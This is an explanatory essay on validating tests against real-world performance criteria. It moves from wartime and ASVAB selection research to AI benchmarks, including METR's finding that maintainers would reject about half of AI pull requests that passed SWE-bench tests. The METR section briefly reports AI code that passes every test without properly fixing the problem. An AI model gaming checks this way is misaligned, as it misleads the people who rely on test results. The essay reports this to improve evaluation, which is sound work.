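The psychologists got combat data only late in the war, because men who had taken the tests took a long time to reach combat. Thorndike described the records as incomplete, inconsistent between units and very hard to use. For fighter pilots, the psychologists had ratings of effectiveness, numbers of enemy planes shot down, decorations, and transfers to other duties. Flanagan considered none of these a satisfactory measure of performance.

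The tests' predictions got weaker as the criterion moved closer to combat. The tests predicted gunnery scores in the training schools to some extent, but generally predicted performance less well in operational training, where pilots learned to fly the planes they would fight in. The correlations with combat records dropped "almost to the vanishing point," in Flanagan's words.

The noise in these records was probably hiding a real relationship between test scores and combat performance. Of the five tests with the highest correlations, four had also done relatively well in the earlier studies: tests of reaction time, coordination, following a moving target and understanding mechanical principles. If the combat records had been pure noise, the order of the tests should have been more or less random. But this doesn't show how strong the relationship was. Even with thousands of tested men and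 government backing, the people best placed to measure whether selection tests predict combat performance never got a clear answer.

For the hospital, the ultimate criterion might be that no patient comes to harm because of a bad handover. Such harm is rare and usually has several causes, so a trial of a few months would contain too few cases to learn from. Even for the narrower claim about allergies, the hospital would need to check about 30,000 summaries and find no omissions to be 95 percent confident that the omission rate is below 1 in 10,000. It will probably have to use something more frequent as an intermediate criterion, such as the number of clinically important facts missing from each summary, and explain why a system that does well on that should also be safe.

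### Relevance matters more than reliability

A criterion can be noisy or measure the wrong thing, and Thorndike thought the second fault was much worse. Noise weakens every correlation, but researchers can partly make up for that by studying more people. An irrelevant criterion can produce strong, repeatable results that are worthless, and a larger study would only increase confidence in them. Thorndike imagined a vocabulary test that predicts grades in gunnery school, because the grades depend partly on written work, but is no use for choosing gunners.

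The National Research Council uses the term "criterion deficiency" for cases where a measure of job performance leaves out important parts of the job. Criterion contamination is the reverse problem, in which things that aren't part of the job affect the measure. Training grades are deficient if they leave out handling equipment. A hands-on test can also be deficient if it covers only a small or unrepresentative part of the work. Deficiency does the most harm when the predictor would have predicted the missing part especially well or badly, because the measure can then make a poor predictor look better than a good one.

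Flanagan's account of wartime training includes two experiments in which the result depended on the choice of criterion. In one, the Army Air Forces were teaching cadets to recognize aircraft from pictures flashed on a screen. The course also included slides of digits to remember and planes to count, which its proponent said would improve perception in general. Psychologists compared 100 students who practiced with these slides to a similar group who didn't. The practice made students better at remembering digits and counting planes but didn't make them better at recognizing aircraft.

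The second experiment compared flash speeds, with about 170 students in each group. On a test with exposures of a fiftieth of a second, students who had trained at that speed did better than those who had trained at one second. They did no better on slower slides, or on a motion-picture test that the psychologists considered the most realistic. Anyone who had tested the students only on the training task would have recommended the faster flashes. A benchmark developer who trains a model on tasks like those in the benchmark, and then reports the benchmark score, is relying on much the same kind of test.

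### Cheaper substitutes for watching people work

Hands-on tests were the JPM Project's best measure of job performance, but they were expensive. In the Air Force, one trained examiner spent four to eight hours with each person, split between hands-on tasks and an interview. So the services also collected cheaper measures from the same people to learn whether future studies could use those instead.

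Written tests of job knowledge correlated fairly well with hands-on scores. In the Army, Marine Corps and Navy jobs that had both measures, the National Research Council reports correlations from .35 for Army vehicle mechanics to .61 for Marine machine gunners. Ratings of how well soldiers did their specific jobs correlated only .18 to .28 with hands-on scores in nine Army jobs. Some Navy and Air Force ratings had higher correlations, but these were erratic. Among Navy machinist's mates, ratings by fellow sailors correlated .45 with hands-on scores for those in the engine room and .13 for those in the generator room.

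Laue and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, using 1,491 airmen in eight jobs. The next table shows their correlations after a correction for range restriction, which raised them. The job knowledge figures come from only four of the jobs.

| Substitute measure | Lowest job | Highest job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview about how to do the task | .56 | .88 | .73 |
| Written job knowledge test | .50 | .80 | .59 |
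| Final grade in technical training | .09 | .68 | .40 |
| Supervisor's ratings of specific tasks | .14 | .51 | .29 |
| Airman's own ratings of specific tasks | .13 | .44 | .29 |
| Supervisor's overall technical rating | .12 | .36 | .25 |

The researchers initially required a correlation of .90 with the hands-on test before treating another measure as interchangeable with it. No measure reached that standard. The interview came closest, but it cost as much to develop as the hands-on test. They also found that supervisors' ratings, airmen's ratings of themselves and test scores formed three separate clusters, so a supervisor and an airman filling in the same form about the same work were largely measuring different things.

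The low figures don't prove that supervisors are bad judges, because ratings may reflect effort and discipline, which Project A treated as separate parts of performance and which a hands-on test mostly misses. Ratings may be a good measure of whether someone turns up on time, but they are a poor substitute for testing whether that person can repair a generator.

The National Research Council suggested a more lenient standard than .90. An inexpensive substitute measure may be good enough, even if it measures something slightly different, as long as it would lead to the same choice of predictors and the same rules for selecting people. A hospital could apply this standard by having doctors check 300 summaries line by line, collecting nurses' ratings of the same summaries, and seeing whether the same system scores best on both. If it does, the ratings might be enough for routine comparisons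 of that kind. The hospital would need to repeat the line-by-line check from time to time, since a new version of the system might write more smoothly but leave out more.

In the Air Force interview, airmen explained how to do a task, pointing to the tools, and those who explained it well could usually do it. This finding probably won't carry over to AI, because language models are trained on a great deal of explanation. A model may write a perfect procedure for reconciling two medication lists and then fail to follow it on a real record. It would therefore be risky to test models by having them explain a job instead of doing it, without first checking that the models that explain it well can also do it.

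### Correcting for an unreliable criterion

The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation between two measures would be if both were perfectly repeatable:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

The National Research Council illustrates this with Navy machinist's mates in the engine room, whose written job knowledge scores correlated .43 with their hands-on scores. The hands-on test had an estimated reliability of .72, and the council assumed .85 for the written test. Dividing .43 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, .78, gives a corrected correlation of .55. The two tests are therefore more closely related than they appear from the raw correlation, but they still don't measure the same thing.

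To judge how useful a predictor is, it makes sense to correct only for measurement error in the criterion. An employer has to use the aptitude scores as they are, errors included, but wants to predict real performance and not one day's luck. The Marine Corps rifleman data show how much difference this correction can make. The last column of the table divides each observed correlation by the square root of the task's reliability.

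| Rifleman's task | Reliability of task score | Correlation with aptitude composite | Corrected for task reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land navigation | .73 | .51 | .60 |
| First aid | .27 | .29 | .56 |
| Squad automatic weapon, basic | .20 | .18 | .40 |
| Live rifle fire | .45 | .13 | .19 |
| Hand grenades | .25 | .02 | .04 |

In the observed correlations, aptitude predicts navigation far better than first aid. After the correction, the two correlations are nearly equal, which suggests that the first aid correlation was low mainly because the score was unreliable. Live rifle fire scores were more reliable than first aid scores, but their correlation with aptitude is still only .19 after correction, so the aptitude composite seems to be a poor predictor of shooting.

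These corrected figures depend on the reliability estimates used to compute them. If the true reliability of the automatic weapon score were .40 instead of .20, its corrected correlation would be .28 instead of .40. Researchers who assume low reliabilities can therefore make a modest correlation look impressive. The National Research Council mentions estimates as high as .80 for the correlation between job knowledge and work samples, but warns that these depend on large adjustments and strong assumptions. The correction also doesn't make a criterion more relevant, so a gunnery grade that depends heavily on vocabulary would be the wrong criterion even if it were perfectly reliable.

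It's better to make the criterion more reliable in the first place. Thorndike separated inconsistency in the person's own performance from changes in outside conditions, such as weather, equipment or the observer. Observing more of the work reduces the effect of a person's inconsistency. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a grenade score with a reliability of .25 would rise to .40 if Marines took the test twice as often, and to .57 if they took it four times as often. Testers can partly control outside conditions by using the same equipment and defining more exactly what the observer should record.

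Two doctors may disagree about whether a fact missing from a summary is important. Before the main study, the hospital can have both of them mark the same 50 summaries, compare their answers and rewrite the instructions that led to disagreements. If the doctors still agree only slightly more often than chance, the hospital can learn little about the benchmark from a low correlation between its scores and the errors they mark.

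### Deciding how much each task counts

A task's weight in the total score can matter as much as its reliability. Suppose a rifleman's total consisted only of land navigation and live fire, scored on a common scale, and that the two tasks correlated .20 (a figure chosen for illustration). The composite would correlate .50 with the total if navigation counted three times as much as live fire, .41 if the two counted equally, and .27 if live fire counted three times as much as navigation.

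The National Research Council wanted people to examine whether a combined score represents the job before treating it as the standard. It did not think the Marines should change their weights, which came from experts' judgments about how important each task is. With an AI system, if the hospital sets the weights after seeing the results, or lets the vendor propose them, it will be easy to find a combination that makes the benchmark look like an excellent predictor. The hospital should also be cautious about adding everything into one total, because a system can make up for a missing allergy with many well-written sentences. The worst errors probably need a separate limit.

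### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

METR's study is one of the clearest checks of an AI benchmark against a more realistic criterion. SWE-bench Verified counts an issue as solved if the new code passes the automated tests. In a real open-source project, a programmer submits the code as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. They care whether the code works, is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the software intact.

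METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and had them review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues. The code came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change. They reviewed the code on GitHub, where such reviews normally happen, and said whether they would accept it and, if not, why.

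All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the automated tests. METR included the 31 failures to find out whether good work was failing the tests, and found this for only 1 of the 27 issues involved. METR therefore assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would reject any pull request that failed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. This is the reliability problem again, because even good code doesn't always get the same decision twice. METR adjusted for it by dividing each model's acceptance rate by .68, so a model with 34 percent of its solutions accepted would score 50 percent.

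After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their automated test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects. The results were very similar when METR instead counted a solution as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable.

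Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The adjusted figure is better for comparing AI code with human code that projects have accepted. A company that wants to forecast how often its own reviewers will approve the AI's first attempt should probably use the unadjusted rate, because its reviewers will be inconsistent too.

Maintainers rejected some code over style and standards, which the automated tests were never meant to measure. They rejected other code for more serious reasons, such as breaking other parts of the software or passing every test without properly fixing the problem. So the tests were a deficient criterion even for judging whether the code worked.

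The benchmark was also an unreliable guide to differences between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work. They rejected most of the additional passing solutions for poor code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 issues, but METR judged its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. However, five models are too few to estimate a validity coefficient with any confidence, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did improve on code quality as well.

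METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. Acceptance rates seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this was weak. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

The study is not a reliable measure of what AI can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thought that better prompting might fix many of the problems. One condition favored the models: maintainers ignored the usual requirement to submit tests along with the code. The maintainers also had to work without the automated checks they normally rely on, and some may have recognized the human changes. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24 points may not apply to later ones.

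A maintainer's approval is only an intermediate criterion. Maintainers give it before anyone has relied on the code for a year or tried to build on it. It also doesn't show whether using the AI saved the team time, which would take something like a randomized trial to find out. METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write and review more of the code.

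## Keeping the field measure free of contamination

Besides leaving out parts of the job, a measure of job performance can include something irrelevant to it, which is called criterion contamination. Suppose the hospital's doctors unintentionally give higher marks to summaries that read like polished exam answers. Systems that are good at exam questions might then get better marks even if they omit just as many allergies as other systems, and the licensing benchmark would seem to predict safety.

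Brogden and Taylor complained in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias* (1950) that psychologists constantly insisted on validating tests but put little effort into working out how to build a criterion. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, still uses their classification of criterion faults, which includes deficiency, contamination, scales with unequal steps, and parts combined with the wrong weights.

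### When contamination does the most harm

If an examiner marks soldiers down for dirty boots during a test of radio repair, and clean boots are unrelated to aptitude, every aptitude test's correlation with the marks weakens in the same proportion. Researchers would therefore still pick the same tests, as Gottfredson (1991) points out in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, following Brogden and Taylor. The choice goes wrong when the irrelevant influence is also related to the predictors, because a test can then seem better because it predicts the contamination. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) treats this as the most serious case, since it can make one predictor look better and another look worse. Gottfredson adds that in practice it is hard to know which kind of contamination is present, or whether there is much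 at all.

Thorndike described the same problem in wartime flying schools, which had different standards for failing cadets. If cadets with high and low test scores were spread evenly among the schools, the different standards only weakened the observed link between scores and graduation. But if one school was trying a new training method and another was using the old one, a difference in strictness would look like an effect of the method. Like an irrelevant criterion, this bias can produce a false result, so Thorndike considered it much more serious than low reliability. A hospital would make the same mistake if it tried one system on a ward with strict reviewers and another on a ward with lenient ones.

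### A worked example

Suppose that doctors' marks depend partly on how well a system really performs and partly on its exam style, meaning a habit of giving confident, well-organized answers in the expected format. Put everything in standard units (average 0, standard deviation 1), and assume that exam style is unrelated to true performance:

doctors' marks = .8 × true performance + .6 × exam style

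A benchmark's correlation with the marks is then .8 times its correlation with true performance, plus .6 times its correlation with exam style. The table shows the result for three invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true performance | Correlation with exam style | Correlation with doctors' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .30 | .50 | .54 |
| B | .45 | 0 | .36 |
| C | .30 | 0 | .24 |

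Benchmark A's apparent validity is .24 + .30 = .54, and more than half of that comes from exam style. Benchmark B predicts true performance much better than A does, but a hospital that trusted the doctors' marks would choose A.

Benchmark C is as valid as A, but exam style doesn't affect its scores, so the contamination lowers its correlation with the field measure from .30 to .24. In this example, contamination makes a benchmark with a true validity of .30 look better than it is whenever it correlates above .10 with exam style.

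The usual ways of improving a study don't help here. Testing more systems would only give a more precise estimate of .54. Correcting for unreliable marks would inflate the estimate further, because exam style is a stable trait and the correction counts any repeatable difference in marks as performance. If the marks had a reliability of .81, the corrected figure for benchmark A would be .60, twice the true value.

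### Written tests and hands-on tests in 13 jobs

The JPM Project came close to testing this directly. It used both written and hands-on tests in 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs, and in every job the ASVAB composite predicted the written scores better than the hands-on scores.

The National Research Council had expected this, because the ASVAB is also a multiple-choice paper test. Vocabulary and grammar help with both tests, as does a short list of possible answers, which a mechanic repairing a generator rarely has. Part of the correlation between two such tests may therefore have nothing to do with the job.

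Laue and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Air Force. The table gives average correlations, without any correction for range restriction.

| Measure of performance | Correlation with ASVAB | Correlation with time in service |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on test | .30 | .31 |
| Interview about how to do the task | .31 | .30 |
| Written job knowledge test | .52 | .27 |
| Performance ratings | .14 | .27 |
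| Final grade in technical training | .61 | -.03 |

The written test results come from only four of the eight jobs, so the choice of jobs may explain some of the gap between .52 and .30. But the interview, which tested whether airmen could describe the work aloud, correlated with the ASVAB about as strongly as the hands-on test did. This suggests that the paper format, more than the need to put knowledge into words, raised the written test's correlation.

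The way researchers measured performance also affected which aptitude looked most useful. When they judged Marine riflemen by a written test, verbal, mathematical and technical aptitude predicted performance about equally well, with verbal slightly ahead and technical slightly behind. When they used a hands-on test, technical aptitude was the best predictor. In the other three Marine jobs, the aptitudes also differed more in how well they predicted hands-on scores than written scores. If the Marines had measured performance only with written tests, they would have had little reason to give technical aptitude extra weight.

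### Do written tests measure something real?

The psychologist John Hunter argued that knowing how to do a job and being able to do it are much the same thing. If so, the higher correlation with written tests might be mostly genuine. Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, combined four studies with 1,474 people to estimate how ability and experience lead to good performance. Job knowledge had the strongest effect on work-sample scores, and ability seemed to improve performance largely by helping people learn the job. The estimates rely on path analysis, which requires researchers to assume in advance what causes what.

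The Air Force figures give Hunter's side some support. Written test scores rose with time in service almost as much as hands-on scores did (.27 compared with .31). If the written test measured only test-taking skill, its scores shouldn't have risen like that, since months of repairing aircraft equipment presumably don't make anyone better at multiple choice.

Hands-on tests may also understate the value of aptitude, so the lower correlation they produce isn't necessarily the true one. Gottfredson points out that researchers often drop rare tasks when they sample from a job, which leaves the routine and well-practiced ones. In combat, people have to improvise when equipment is damaged or parts are missing, which probably demands more reasoning.

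The 13-job comparison is good evidence that the type of test matters, but it can't separate shared test-taking skill from real job knowledge. Project A gives a rough idea of how much this contamination could matter. Removing the influence of skill at written tests lowered the ASVAB's correlation with technical proficiency by about a quarter, so even if all of that drop was contamination, a substantial relationship remained.

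### Raters who know the score

Contamination can also come from the rater. In an example from SIOP, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions at work. Knowing the score may affect the rating as much as the decisions do. The test would then appear to predict performance even if it measured nothing, because its scores influenced the ratings used to evaluate it.

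Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, found that how much supervisors liked their subordinates was very strongly associated with the ratings they gave, separately from the employees' ability. Supervisors' expectations of new employees were related to their ratings after one month but not after five. Shared ethnicity made no difference at one month, but by five months supervisors gave higher ratings to people of their own ethnic group. They found no evidence of sex bias.

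When Lefkowitz and Battista controlled for these influences, their estimates of the employment test's validity fell substantially. This may be an overcorrection, because supervisors may like some people for doing good work, and controlling for liking would then remove some real performance along with the bias.

Schmidt and his coauthors found that supervisors' ratings depended several times more on what workers knew than on how they did in a work sample. Perhaps supervisors hear people talk about the job more often than they watch them do it. A doctor reading an AI system's fluent prose could easily make the same mistake and rate the system on how knowledgeable it sounds rather than on how well it does the work.

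Even hands-on tests depend on the examiner. Gottfredson cites research in which military instructors who were supposed to be testing people coached them and gave them feedback instead. The purpose of the rating also matters. She cites evidence that scores on the same performance measure were sometimes uncorrelated when one set was collected for research and the other for formal appraisals. Nurses might rate a summarizer differently if they thought low ratings would get rid of it.

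### Contamination in AI evaluation

A hospital with thousands of summaries to check may want to use a language model to grade them. A grader from the same model family as one of the systems may give higher scores to that system's phrasing and may also share its weaknesses. If both models tend to miss allergies in scanned letters, the grader will mark a summary that omits them as complete.

Favoritism of this kind can produce a high validity coefficient even when the benchmark doesn't predict quality. Suppose four systems score 90, 88, 80 and 78 on a benchmark, and doctors would give all four the same mark for their summaries. The grader belongs to the same family as the top two and gives each of them five extra points. The correlation between benchmark scores and grades is now .98. The risk is greatest when a comparison includes only a few families, because benchmark scores within a family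 tend to be similar and a related grader would make the grades similar too.

The hospital can measure this bias by having doctors mark a random sample of the same summaries. If the grader's marks are 6 points above the doctors' for models in its own family and 1 point above for other models, its bias toward its own family is about 5 points. Marking every system too high by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but it can lead the hospital to judge an unsafe system safe.

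Reference answers can introduce the same bias in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a doctor writes a model summary for each record, starting from an AI draft to save time. If the draft leaves out a drug interaction and the doctor doesn't notice, the reference will leave it out too. A system related to the drafting model will match the reference closely, while a better system that mentions the interaction may lose marks for adding unnecessary material. A human grader who compares each summary with the reference wouldn't fix this. People's standards can shift in a similar way when they work with AI every day, as METR expects of software maintainers.

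Reputation is probably a bigger problem for AI systems than for recruits. A sergeant may never see a soldier's aptitude score, but AI companies use benchmark scores in their marketing, as Ganhotra noted. Nurses who have heard that a system topped the rankings may forgive its mistakes or blame themselves for not understanding a confusing summary. Lefkowitz and Battista's findings on expectations suggest that this effect might fade with experience, so a four-week pilot could be especially misleading. This is a guess, since nurses' views of software may not develop as supervisors' views of people do.

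Researchers can also use a second benchmark in place of field performance, which is like predicting one written test with another. Both benchmarks may reward the same answer format or cover material that the same models saw in training. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size and other benchmark results, commonsense scores consistently helped to predict only a few of their other test tasks. But some of what two benchmarks share isn't contamination. General ability helps with both test questions and real work, so removing everything the benchmarks share can hide a real relationship, much as ignoring written tests would discard real job knowledge.

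### Blind grading

The simplest protection is to keep graders from knowing which system wrote each summary. The hospital can remove product names, put every summary in the same layout, shuffle them, and include some that doctors wrote. It should also hide the benchmark scores from the graders.

Hiding the source doesn't always work, because people can recognize style, as some of METR's maintainers may have done with the human-written code. After the doctors mark each summary, the hospital can ask them to guess which system wrote it. If they guess right much more often than chance, the marks may still reflect the systems' reputations.

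Hiding the name does even less when the grader is a language model, since it may respond to familiar phrasing without any label. Choosing a grader from a family that isn't in the comparison should help, but its habits may resemble those of the systems it grades, so the hospital would still need the doctors' sample. Similarly, a doctor should write the reference answers before seeing any AI draft, using the record itself to list the facts each summary must contain.

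### Recording outcomes independently

Thorndike thought the best criterion was potentially one that left a lasting record, because anyone could score it again later. In one series of studies, cameras mounted on gunners' weapons filmed where the gunners were aiming as a fighter attacked, and the psychologists briefed both pilots so that the attacks would be as similar as possible. In another, student navigators flew in formation and recorded their positions in logs. Two qualified navigators in the lead plane provided the correct positions for comparison.

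These records greatly reduced the influence of raters' opinions, but they were often unreliable. Over ten missions, the gun-camera scores had reliabilities from .26 to .78, with only 16 gunners for each type of equipment. For bombing accuracy, the reliabilities ranged from -.08 to .18. For the navigators' position errors, they ranged from -.16 to .13, which Thorndike considered consistent with zero reliability. Outside conditions, including the other members of the crew, caused part of the unreliability.

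The hospital's equivalent might be the pharmacy's record of prescriptions it had to correct, provided the pharmacists don't know which system wrote the summaries. Such corrections will be rare, and their number will depend on how sick the patients are. Thorndike suggested rotating crew members to separate one person's contribution from another's, and the hospital could likewise rotate systems among wards.

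A system's reputation can also bias these records. If nurses trust a famous system, they may check the original notes less often and report fewer errors. The recorded error rate would then fall even though the summaries were no better. To avoid this, someone has to compare a random sample of summaries with the patients' full records, whether or not anyone has reported an error.

### Adding a second criterion

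SIOP recommends using several criteria when evaluating changes in an organization, which helps detect contamination if the criteria measure performance in different ways. In the worked example, suppose the hospital also uses a checklist to count missing facts, and reverses the scale so that a higher score means fewer omissions. This score depends on true performance as much as the doctors' marks do (.8), but the rest of it is random error instead of exam style.

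Benchmark A would correlate .24 with the checklist score and .54 with the doctors' marks. A gap that large should make the hospital suspect that the benchmark and the marks share something besides performance. The checklist score has a reliability of .64 in this example, so dividing .24 by the square root of .64 gives the true validity, .30. With real data the answer would be less exact, because the hospital would have to estimate the checklist's reliability and the checklist would also have some contamination.

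The same irrelevant influence shouldn't be able to affect both criteria. Nurses' ratings would be a poor check on doctors' marks, because smooth writing could raise both. Counting omitted allergies would be a better check, as long as the person counting works from the patient's record.

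## Checking the benchmark scores themselves

Measuring field performance well doesn't correct errors in the test scores. In the mid-1970s Robert Barrow, the Marine Corps general in charge of recruit training, took a puzzle to Bill Sims, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA). According to the new ASVAB, the latest recruits were the brightest ever, but drill instructors found them unusually slow. CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery* describes the two causes Sims found. A faulty conversion from raw scores to percentiles was adding 15 to 17 points to low scorers' results, and some recruiters were coaching applicants on the test.

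### The faulty conversion

An applicant's raw AFQT score, which could reach about 70, was the number of correct answers to questions on vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial perception. One version of a test may be harder than another, so the services converted raw scores to percentiles of a fixed reference group, the people serving in the US military at the end of 1944. To link a new test to a reference group, researchers normally give the same people both the new test and an older one. If 30 percent of them score below 28 on the old test and 30 percent score below 35 on the new one, then 35 on the new test should earn the same percentile as 28 on the old one.

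The services didn't do this accurately when they introduced new ASVAB forms in January 1976. They used various ad hoc procedures instead, according to *The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination* (Angrist, 1993). The next table shows part of the original conversion and the corrected one, from *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted* (Boyer, 1981).

| Raw score | Original percentile | Corrected percentile |
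|---|---|---|
| 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 31 | 30 | 17 |
| 37 | 45 | 27 |
| 41 | 58 | 35 |
| 50 | 75 | 60 |
| 60 | 92 | 84 |
| 69 | 99 | 99 |

The error was largest, at 23 points, for a raw score of 41. To be placed in Category III instead of Category IV, an applicant needed 32 correct answers under the original conversion and 39 under the corrected one.

The services had early evidence of a problem by April 1976, and that September they lowered the percentiles in the upper categories. Sims's studies later showed that the revised scale still gave low scorers percentiles that were much too high. The Office of the Secretary of Defense doubted that the test could be so wrong, and both CNA studies had covered only Marine recruits, so the Office ordered a study of applicants to all the services. The Army Research Institute did the study and confirmed the error in October 1979. For the final correction, researchers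 compared the 1976 forms with a Vietnam-era AFQT in samples of high school students, who presumably had no coaching from recruiters. The services began using the corrected scale and new test forms in October 1980.

By then, CNA reports, the services had enlisted about 360,000 people whose scores should have made them ineligible. *Reassessing Project 100,000* (Warne, 2026) repeats a higher count of 423,590 from a 1991 book by Laurence and Ramsberger. Angrist cites an estimate that 25.6 percent of the men who enlisted from 1976 to 1980, and 41 percent of the Black men, would not have qualified under the traditional standards. The correction therefore closed military careers to many Black applicants in particular.

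An ordinary validity study would probably have missed the error. Recruits with higher original percentiles also had higher corrected ones, so the faulty conversion hardly changed their ranking, and the correlation between scores and job performance would have been about the same. But the minimum scores no longer excluded the people they were meant to exclude, because a recruit recorded at the 30th percentile was actually at the 17th. Drill instructors noticed the problem because they were comparing recruits with those of earlier years.

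Coaching does change the ranking, since it raises only some people's scores. Sims developed a method for identifying the recruiters responsible, and the Marine Corps eliminated the practice. In general, analysts can look for coaching by giving a second test of the same abilities. Coached applicants should do noticeably worse on it than on the test they prepared for. If most of the applicants whose scores drop came through the same few recruiters, an innocent explanation is unlikely.

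### How the wrongly admitted recruits performed

The mistake helped researchers because the services had unknowingly admitted many people they would normally have rejected, so nobody was likely to treat these recruits differently. Boyer studied 12,781 men who joined the Navy between July and September 1977, and calculated that 1,581 of them should have been ineligible under the corrected scale and the Navy's 1981 rules. Correcting the scores on file raised the share of the sample in Categories IV and V from about 3 percent to about 25 percent.

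By July 1980, 49 percent of the eligible men had completed A-School, the Navy's job training, compared with 15 percent of the ineligible men. Most of this gap came from differences in who attended. Among men who had either passed or failed, Boyer reports pass rates of 94 percent for the eligible and 90 percent for the ineligible. The services use ASVAB scores to decide who qualifies for technical schools, so A-School completion partly measures the test score itself, making it a contaminated criterion. But the pass rates probably understate the difference in ability, because the few ineligible men who got into A-School were likely the more promising ones.

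About 71 percent of the eligible men were still serving in July 1980, compared with about 57 percent of the ineligible men. Schooling explains most of this gap.

| Schooling | Still serving, eligible | Still serving, ineligible | Finished A-School, eligible | Finished A-School, ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school graduates | 79% | 75% | 57% | 19% |
| Equivalency certificate (GED) | 58% | 33% | 39% | 17% |
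| No diploma | 55% | 51% | 29% | 14% |

Among men with the same schooling, eligible men were only about 4 percentage points more likely to stay in the Navy. This comparison leaves out the GED row, which includes just 12 ineligible men. Graduates who fell below the corrected minimum were much more likely to still be in the Navy than men without a diploma who had met it. This fits the Project A finding that aptitude tests predict technical skill much better than they predict discipline.

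Boyer counted an ineligible man as successful if he had finished A-School, reached pay grade E-4 and stayed in the Navy. Only 89 of the 1,581 had done all three. Oddly, 26 of these came from the 87 men in Category V, whom the law barred from enlisting. Their high success rate may be a fluke in a small group, as Boyer warned, or some of them may have scored below their true ability.

Boyer used training, promotion and retention because the services had no accepted measure of job performance at the time. The study therefore supports the claim that men below the minimum were less likely to have a normal Navy career, but it is much weaker evidence about how well they did their work.

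### Project 100,000

A decade earlier the military had lowered its standards on purpose. Project 100,000 admitted 341,127 men between October 1966 and the end of 1971, 91 percent of them under relaxed test standards and the rest under relaxed physical standards. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted to give disadvantaged young men useful skills. According to the National Research Council, officials also doubted whether aptitude tests predicted performance on the job, as opposed to in training. Most of the men admitted under the relaxed test standards had AFQT scores between the 10th and 20th percentiles.

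Warne brings together the results, which come mainly from government reports. The table covers all the services combined.

| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Failed basic training, October 1966 to June 1969 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Failed basic training, July 1969 to June 1970 | 12.4% | 4.4% |
| Minor (nonjudicial) punishment within about two years | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Court-martial within about two years | 3.0% | 1.4% |
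| Reached E-4 or higher after 19 to 24 months | 66.7% | 81.6% |

The failure rate for basic training more than doubled in the later period, and early discharges rose too, reaching 37.8 percent in the Marine Corps. Warne thinks the discharges probably rose because the military needed fewer men as it withdrew from Vietnam. Attrition depends on how much an organization wants to keep people as well as on how they perform, so comparing attrition rates from different years is risky.

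The best evidence on actual work comes from an Army study of armor crewmen, repairmen, supply specialists and cooks. In all four jobs, soldiers in Categories I to III did better on hands-on tasks after training than the lower-scoring soldiers in Category IV. Category IV armor crewmen and cooks took at least five years to catch up, and Category IV repairmen and supply specialists never did. Supervisors nevertheless rated most soldiers in every category as satisfactory.

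These comparisons probably understate how much aptitude matters, because the services generally gave the men undemanding jobs and let many of them repeat parts of their training. When the Navy gave 30 of them extra help in a sequence of airframe repair courses, more than 85 percent still had to repeat each of the last two courses, and six failed the final one. The usual failure rate for the sequence was 1.2 percent.

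McNamara ordered that supervisors not be told which men belonged to the project, which should have limited bias in their ratings. But everyone knew the project existed, so a commander could easily assume that a struggling soldier was part of it. The test scores were also less trustworthy than usual. Some men may have deliberately answered questions wrong to avoid the draft, and Navy and Air Force recruiters allegedly coached bright applicants to do badly so they would count toward the quota of low scorers.

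Most of the men in both groups still got through training. Inflated scores lead to more failures, but not every recruit fails, which may help explain why the ASVAB error lasted more than four years.

### Percentiles and reference groups for AI systems

The closest parallel to the ASVAB's conversion error is a claim such as "our system scores higher than 90 percent of doctors." The percentage depends on which doctors took the test. If many of them were retaking an exam they had failed, the same number of correct answers would earn a much higher percentile than among first-time candidates. The hospital should ask for the raw score and a description of the comparison group.

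Scores on different versions of a benchmark may not be comparable. Suppose a vendor's previous system scored 70 percent on version 1 and its new one scores 80 percent on version 2. If the previous system also scores 80 percent on version 2, the increase came from an easier benchmark. Running several models on both versions shows how the two sets of scores compare, just as giving the same recruits two tests does.

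### Questions the model has already seen

Leakage happens when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model is then in much the same position as a coached recruit, even if nobody cheated. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which may include public benchmark questions and discussions of the answers.

A developer can search its training data for exact copies of the test questions, but the search misses translations and close paraphrases, and buyers usually can't repeat it. A better check for a buyer is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Suppose the hospital's vendor reports 90 percent on 500 published licensing questions, and the system gets 81 percent on 300 new ones. The gap could be due to leakage or to the new questions being harder.

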